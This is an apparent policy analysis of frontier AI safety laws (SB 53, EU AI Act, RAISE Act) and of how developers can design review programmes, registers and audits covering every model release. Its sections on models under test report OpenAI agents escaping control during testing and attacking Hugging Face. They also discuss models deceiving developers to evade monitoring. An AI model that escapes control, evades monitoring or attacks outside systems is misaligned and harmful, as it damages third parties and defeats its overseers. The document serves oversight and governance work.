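Models that learn while people use them would need a different arrangement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant whose training never stops, so staff never replace one version with the next, and a component trigger would never apply. The developer could still run the drift and capability tests on a schedule and compare each result with the last version that had a full review.

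## Meeting the legal duties that attach to each model

The laws on frontier models mostly require documents. A developer has to write a safety framework, follow it, and report on each model the law covers, but it largely chooses its own tests. Careful testing therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, and a developer can comply fully after a thin review.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
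|---|---|---|
| Which models? | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What must exist at release? | A public framework and a public transparency report | A Model Report for the EU's AI Office |
| What counts as a changed model? | A "substantially modified" version, which each large developer defines for itself | A change that undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks |
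| Who checks? | The Attorney General, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model can therefore cross the threshold after launch. The law does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but that model becomes a frontier model once its developer adds more than 10^25 operations of training.

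SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a basic report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to publish the basic report.

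SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report before or when it deploys the model. A model card published three weeks late, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was in 2025, would now break the law if the model were above the threshold. Labeling the release "Experimental" would not exempt it, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

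No report is due when a developer gives a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. It can be unclear whether a limited preview qualifies for this exception, because that depends on whether the partners mostly test the model or mostly use it for their own work. OpenAI avoided the problem with GPT-5.6 by publishing a card on the first day of the preview. That is the safest practice, since a developer can't be sure what its partners will do.

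A report can comply with SB 53 and still leave out much of what a full review covers, such as how a model responds to a suicidal user. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

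The developer also doesn't have to state how much computing went into training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model with no report was below the threshold or its developer broke the law. The same problem made it hard to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor should ask for that version.

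ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection, since it gives no agency a routine power to inspect test results. But it protects safety staff who report violations, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors every quarter. A missing test is most likely to come to light if someone who knows about it reports it in one of these ways.

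### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Developers of all these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. But the EU report goes to a regulator, while California's must be public. A model with no public system card may therefore still have a report on file with the EU regulator.

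Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer's later work on a model generally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a change usually leads to an updated report rather than a new one. OpenAI describes the test for an update as whether something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially raises risk, and a serious incident. The second example is useful because it can cover system changes that don't alter the model's weights.

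Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25. Very few customers who fine-tune a model will come close to it, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

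The Code also allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Appendix 2.2 applies this test to one risk at a time. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different ways for it to cause harm and knows of no difference in its design or safeguards that would raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the model already assessed on short benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

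That last condition is stricter than it sounds. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, is smaller than Sol but beat it on the NanoGPT research task. If that task were one of the benchmarks, Sol could not serve as the reference model for risks from automated research, though it might still serve as the reference model for cyberattack risks. A benchmark with only 50 questions could not meet the condition because its margin of error would be too large.

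The EU's fines could be much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

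The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no such clause. New York later amended the act, and for anyone who releases small models, the most important thing to check is whether the final text still includes this clause.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York measures, along with proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, as part of an emerging consensus on publishing and following safety frameworks. SB 315 may still differ from the other measures in which models it covers, how it defines a modified model or what penalties it sets, so a report written for California may not satisfy Illinois.

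### Three releases under these laws

In this example, the invented developer from the discussion of review triggers has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU Code. It releases the flagship, a Pro setting that uses the same weights, and the small distilled model.

| Release | California | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Report due by release | Model Report due | Covered |
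| Pro setting | Depends on the developer's definition of "substantially modified" | Updated report due if Pro undermines the earlier risk decision | Not established |
| Small distilled model | Probably no report | Probably no Model Report | Depends on the distillation clause |

The flagship model is the easy case because it is above every threshold, and one system card can meet California's requirement if it includes everything the statute lists.

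The Pro setting adds nothing to the training compute, so in California it counts only if it is a substantially modified version of the flagship. SB 53 leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its nearest passage, on updating Model Reports, applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Customers and regulators therefore have no stated test for whether OpenAI's next Pro version counts in California.

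GPT-5.4 Pro came out two months after SB 53 took effect and has no card of its own. If Pro is legally the same model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the card published for Thinking that day probably covers it. If Pro is a substantially modified version, OpenAI should have published a report on it. I think a court is more likely to accept the first reading, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training. That result would be unsatisfactory for anyone who bought Pro because it was more capable.

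Google faced the same question after it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before launch.

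A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model, though the timing is only circumstantial evidence. If the inference is right, the public had a new model for seven days while Google pointed to an older model's results. Otherwise, a mode more than doubled a model's score on a hard benchmark, and a developer would struggle to explain why that was not a substantial modification.

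Whether California's SB 53 covers the small model depends on how the developer made it, so two equally capable models could carry different legal duties. The small model's own training took 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the law's threshold. But SB 53 also counts the original run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". If the developer had removed parts of the flagship and trained what remained, the flagship's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would count and the small model would be covered. Training a fresh model on the flagship's answers does not obviously modify the flagship, so the small model is probably not covered.

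In the EU, under the Commission's guidelines, the computing a developer uses to generate training data counts toward a model's total. Generating the small model's training text with the flagship took about 5 × 10^24 operations, which brings the small model's total to 5.6 × 10^24, a little over half the EU threshold. With about 9 trillion tokens of generated text instead of 5 trillion, the small model would cross the threshold. A developer that doesn't record how much computing it spends on generated text can't determine whether its model does.

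That record could also matter in New York. Suppose each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training the small model would then cost about $0.8 million, and generating its text about $6.9 million. The distillation clause, as the legislature passed it, would cover the small model only if the cost of generating the text counted.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

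SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, and the Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of doing so.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

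OpenAI disputed this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's system card. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process. Proxy tests and expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had found no such long-range autonomy in the model.

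Critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so the finding that the model "did not demonstrate" it does not establish that the model lacks it.

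SB 53 makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the explanation in the system card changed what the framework required, the change belonged in a revised framework. Otherwise, OpenAI has to show that the framework's original wording already meant what the system card says. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

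I think The Midas Project has the stronger argument, although no court has ruled on it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework a day before the launch.

### The complaint about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By the time of the second complaint, OpenAI had named its Frontier Governance Framework as its compliance document under SB 53. The framework covers four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes up to three risk tiers for each, though the manipulation entry is only a placeholder.

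In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the cards had a section for any of the four categories. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

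That reply is partly persuasive for the cyber and biological categories. The cyber tiers use nearly the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can work out that it belongs in the third tier. The biological tiers also match closely. In its framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

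The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which covers only part of that risk, so readers can't convert its rating into one for loss of control. The Frontier Governance Framework states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of any such assessment and its results. If OpenAI made this estimate for Astra, the card should include a summary. Otherwise, OpenAI has to explain why its framework allowed it to skip the estimate.

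The three releases could cost OpenAI at most $3 million if each counts as one violation. For a company of its size, a finding that it broke the law would matter more than the fine.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic also published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. It has risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Which commitments a developer can be fined for breaking therefore depends on which document it has named as its framework under SB 53. The prohibition on misleading statements is broader, because it covers a developer's claims about catastrophic risk in any document.

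### What the Attorney General has done

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. In February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation of the first complaint. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that he has acted on either complaint.

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes his view that developers have a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. Bonta sued on 16 November.

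The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed protections that its public models have, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

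According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If every incident counted once against both named defendants, the total would be:

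80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently and reach a higher figure. The state has also asked for injunctions, which could affect OpenAI's model testing far more than a fine of this size would.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General. But Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office complains the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

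### Models still under test

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident shows why. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authority, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
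- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack was the type of event the second part covers, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but it caused far less harm than the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The first and third parts don't apply because nobody was hurt.

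Only the fourth leaves much room for argument. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived the company rather than escaped while nobody was watching.

The duty to publish a report would not have helped either, since it begins when a developer deploys a model to others. The EU's AI Act similarly generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

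SB 53 has some rules for internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state may know a good deal about internal testing that outsiders can't see. But a quarterly summary is of little use against an attack that lasts two and a half days.

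Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called for a legal requirement for developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models getting around a developer's internal controls.

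This proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack because it sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. But monitoring detects an escape only after it has begun, so a duty to review the model and its test environment before the first run would do more to prevent one. Dario Amodei's proposal for assessment before training comes closer to such a duty, as did SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

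Monitoring also costs money. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and notes that legal requirements could affect smaller competitors. OpenAI has already paid for much of this work, so it would have to spend less to comply than a rival starting from nothing. That is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but not to reject it. The legislature could begin with large developers, as SB 53 does for its most demanding duties.

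Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It is unclear whether either bill changes how SB 53 treats models under test.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Its main argument is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. A bad rule could become entrenched, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed.

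The report also acknowledges that the arrangements for checking are unfinished. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government is told about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack especially supports the second recommendation. The report identifies other choices the state still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. More detailed frameworks would probably have prevented much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

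Several contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the answers. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and the report discloses this.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, and the need for verification would be a good reason to make developers disclose training compute. The department could also recommend a clear rule on distillation, but it can't make either change itself. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with these yearly recommendations,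 so the legislature must make any change to the definitions.

Congress could also override California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws but did not propose a federal duty to publish a safety framework. Until Congress acts, a developer has to plan for California's and the EU's rules now, and for New York's from January.

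## Designing a review programme that covers every model

Few developers could fully review every release, and one that tried would probably rush the reviews of its new models to keep up with the small updates. A workable programme gives every release some review and puts most of the effort into the riskiest ones. It needs six parts.

| Part | Failure it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register of every release | A model reaches users without the safety staff knowing about it | Engineering work, and a short delay for each change |
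| Minimum review for every release | A small update turns out to be more capable or less safe than anyone expected | A few staff-days per release |
| Fuller review for riskier releases | Experts spend their time on trivial updates | Harm if someone puts a release in the wrong tier |
| Rule for proxy results | A variant relies on test results that don't fit it | A comparison test for each variant |
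| Recorded waivers | Staff skip a test once, then keep skipping it | Senior staff's time, and some late launches |
| Outside check of the register | The developer leaves a model off its own list | Access for outsiders, with some risk of leaks |

The register matters most, because the other parts of the programme only work for releases listed in it. If staff fill it in by hand, they will miss some releases. A developer can prevent this by building the register into its deployment system, so that no server loads new weights or a new system prompt without a register number. Urgent fixes would need a number too, so on-call staff should be able to create an entry in a minute and complete it the next day.

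Each entry should list the exact snapshot, the model it came from, and every name and setting through which people can reach it. It should also give the dates of first internal and first outside use, the tier, and who chose it. Internal models need entries too, since the model behind the Hugging Face attack had never been released.

The minimum review has to come before anyone chooses a tier, because its results are the best evidence for that choice. In five staff-days, a team could run automated capability tests at the strongest available setting and a fixed set of safety prompts at several settings, read the answers that differ from those of the last fully reviewed model, and record the tier with reasons. The person who chooses the tier should not be responsible for the launch date, and should choose the higher tier if unsure.

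### A year with 20 releases

Every figure in this example is invented. A developer makes 20 releases in a year and sorts them into three tiers.

| Type of release | Number | Staff-days each | Total staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, full review | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Variant, comparison test and some red-teaming | 7 | 40 | 280 |
| Update, minimum review | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All releases | 20 | | 1,530 |

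Full reviews of all 20 models, at 400 staff-days each, would take 8,000 staff-days. The tiered programme saves 6,470 of those, or 81%. If one person works 220 days a year, the tiered programme needs about seven people. Full reviews for every model would need about 36, many of them specialists whom other developers also want to hire.

The three new models take up 78% of the tiered budget. Dropping the minimum review for all ten updates would save only 50 staff-days, or 3%, so staff time is a poor reason for leaving small updates out.

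To compare the risks, suppose that some releases have a serious fault and that shorter reviews miss more of them.

| Type of release | Chance of a serious fault | Chance the review misses it | Expected missed faults per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 20% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Variant | 2% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Update | 0.5% | 80% | 0.004 |

Over the year, the expected number of missed faults is:

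(3 × 0.02) + (7 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.004) = 0.17

That is about one missed fault every six years. If all 20 releases had a full review, the figure would be 0.079 a year, or about one every 13 years. The tiers therefore save 81% but roughly double the risk. The developer could offset some of the added risk by spending part of the saving on better reviews of the new models. If those reviews missed 5% of faults instead of 10%, the total would fall by 0.03.

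### What one wrong tier does

Now suppose one of the seven variants is as risky as a new model. It might be a small distilled model that turned out to be nearly as capable as the flagship. The table shows the whole year's results for four ways of handling it.

| How the developer treats the release | Staff-days for the year | Saving against 8,000 | Expected missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a new model, correctly | 1,890 | 6,110 (76%) | 0.18 |
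| As a variant | 1,530 | 6,470 (81%) | 0.26 |
| As an update | 1,495 | 6,505 (81%) | 0.32 |
| Leaves it off the register | 1,490 | 6,510 (81%) | 0.36 |

Treating the release as a variant saves another 360 staff-days but raises the expected number of missed faults by 44%. Leaving it off the register doubles that number. Either mistake would show up in the developer's accounts as a small gain in efficiency.

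A full review of the risky variant would take 360 staff-days and cut the expected number of missed faults by 0.08. The same review of an ordinary variant would cut it by only 0.008. A second opinion on the tier of all 17 variants and updates would take 17 staff-days, about 1% of the budget.

The result depends heavily on the 20% chance of a fault. If the release were no riskier than an ordinary variant, the choice of tier would not have been a mistake. But staff are more likely to choose a tier that is too low than one that is too high, because a lower tier lets them launch sooner. A developer should therefore expect most of its errors to result in too little review.

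### Release deadlines or regular reports

People who design these programmes disagree about whether to require a review before each release or a regular report covering all of a developer's models, regardless of when they were released.

The case for a release deadline is that everyone in the company already works towards it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, recalls that one original goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that can't release a model until its protections are ready has a strong reason to finish them. A quarterly report creates less pressure, because the product is already on sale and a weak report doesn't delay a launch.

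The case against requiring a safety report by launch day is that developers launch in a rush. If the report can delay a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, even if quality suffers. Researchers may waste effort by cramming the work into a few days. The rule can also encourage staff to treat a model as harmless until launch, even though it could be stolen or misused internally before then.

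A review tied to a release can end too early, as GPT-5.5's did. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and other outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix for serious cyber jailbreaks, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI could have delayed the launch until the institute had repeated its test.

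Regular reports would ease some of this pressure. They can also cover internal models, which have no launch date. But a report may come out months after a risky model goes on sale.

### How Anthropic combines them

Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all models that were publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

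If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, published the report 30 days later and published the next one six months after that, the new model would not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace the model could have had two successors by then.

Anthropic reduces this problem in two ways. It publishes system cards with new models, so outsiders should see test results well before the company's overall judgement of the risk. It also promises a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases between reports. For an internal model, this analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

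The policy therefore already combines release-tied and regular review. This works well for a new flagship, which would get an analysis at launch. It works less well for a compressed variant that is no more capable than the original but refuses fewer dangerous requests, because the variant would have to wait for the next regular report. Anthropic could analyse it there with similar models if it justified the grouping. The internal rule also depends on Anthropic's own finding, so it offers little protection against a model whose danger the company hasn't noticed.

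A better combination would require all testing before release but leave most of the reporting until afterwards. Before any release, the developer would complete the register entry, the minimum review and the tests for the release's tier, and obtain approval. It would publish a short statement of the results at launch and a full account of each new model within 30 days. Every quarter, it would publish a report on every entry in the register, including models it had already withdrawn. In that report, it would explain which models it had grouped together and whether it still agreed with each choice of tier.

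If each quarterly report took 40 staff-days, four reports a year would add 160 staff-days to the hypothetical programme, or about 10%. Where the law requires a report by the day of release, the developer would have to finish that report ahead of the quarterly schedule.

Tests would still face launch pressure under this arrangement, because they must finish before the launch to prevent a bad release. The developer can ease that pressure by making its safeguards strong enough for the models it expects to have in six months. Results from one model could then support decisions about the next for a while. But a sudden jump in capabilities would erase this safety margin, so the minimum review would still have to check for one.

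### Finding a model that isn't on the list

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know about a model that the review programme has missed. Anthropic's policy lets them raise possible breaches anonymously, including with an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In its policy updates, Anthropic also describes a way to ask informal questions, which would suit someone who has noticed an unfamiliar model name but isn't sure anyone has broken a rule.

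Outside checks vary a great deal in whether they would find the same model.

| Outside check | Would it find an unlisted public model? | Would it find an unlisted internal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor who samples from the register | No | No |
| Auditor who compares the register with server records | Yes | Yes, if the records include internal servers |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Probably, if it looked | Probably, if it looked |
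| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Only by chance | Only by chance |
| Small team that tests models after release | Often, if the model has a public name | No |

### Auditors and the register

An auditor who picks five of the 20 entries in the hypothetical register at random has a 25% chance of including the one in the wrong tier. If the developer had left that release off the register, the auditor would miss it even after examining every entry. Sampling the register can therefore show whether its entries are accurate, but not whether it is complete.

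To test whether the register is complete, the auditor has to start from records created for another purpose. Server logs show which weights the developer is running, and billing records show which model names customers paid for. A computer can match every identifier in those records to a register entry, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Sampling is still useful for checking the quality of the reviews, which is slower.

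Comparing lists can also suggest how many releases are missing from both. Suppose the register has 18 releases, the auditor finds 15 in an independent search of the server records, and 13 appear in both. The estimated total is:

(18 × 15) / 13 ≈ 21

One list has 18 releases and the other has 15, with 13 on both, so together they contain 20 different releases. Multiplying 18 by 15 and dividing by 13 gives an estimated total of about 21, so about one release is probably missing from both lists. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that being on one list does not affect a release's chance of being on the other. A deliberately hidden model would probably be absent from both, so the true total could be higher.

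An audit report should therefore state which records the auditor used and who chose them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how well they explained the circumstances of the tests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was under evaluation, but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. These scores measure reporting, so a careful audit could still get a low one. But readers need to know what access the auditor had in order to judge a finding that no models were missing.

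Staufer and colleagues also recommend stating what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning or a changed component. A completeness audit is out of date as soon as the next unregistered model is released, so it needs to run continuously or at least every quarter.

Auditing of this kind is still new. Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 and has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it is following its policy's main procedures. Anthropic promises in the policy that Risk Reports will cover all publicly deployed models, so that review would be a good time to check the list against server records.

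Anthropic's external reviews of its Risk Reports are less suitable for checking that every model is covered. They are compulsory only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers examine the reasoning in the report, so they would have nothing to examine for a model that Anthropic had left out.

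### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

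Having reviewers work inside a developer could be a big improvement on testing by invitation, because they might come across models that outside testers were not invited to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes inviting outside experts to test the company's frontier models.

Anthropic has given the broadest access so far. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about its practices, and METR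 can publicly question a redaction.

METR's team could probably find an unlisted model with that access, but only if it deliberately compared the systems with a list. Announcing that it was doing so would help. METR can't see customer data, so it could miss a version that Anthropic had fine-tuned for a single customer. Other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes.

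OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it named four assessors:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months.
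- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is examining what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is assessing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot lasts six weeks.

These projects are useful, but a missing model could easily go unnoticed in all four. Apollo and Transluce receive "selected" models, so OpenAI decides which ones they see, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a job that would include checking the register. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second project in early 2027, which would include information on how test results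 affect release decisions. That project would be a good opportunity to ask for the full list of releases.

Assessors are less likely to discover an unlisted model by chance when their access to staff conversations is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in the article that Boise State Public Radio carried, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might well mention such a model. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

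Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI released a variant without a review. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable, but readers would learn only that Apollo's account was incomplete.

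Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with OpenAI, which reportedly fired them over how they shared information with outside researchers. Even so, the published terms support their objection that the arrangements do not provide the access Altman promised.

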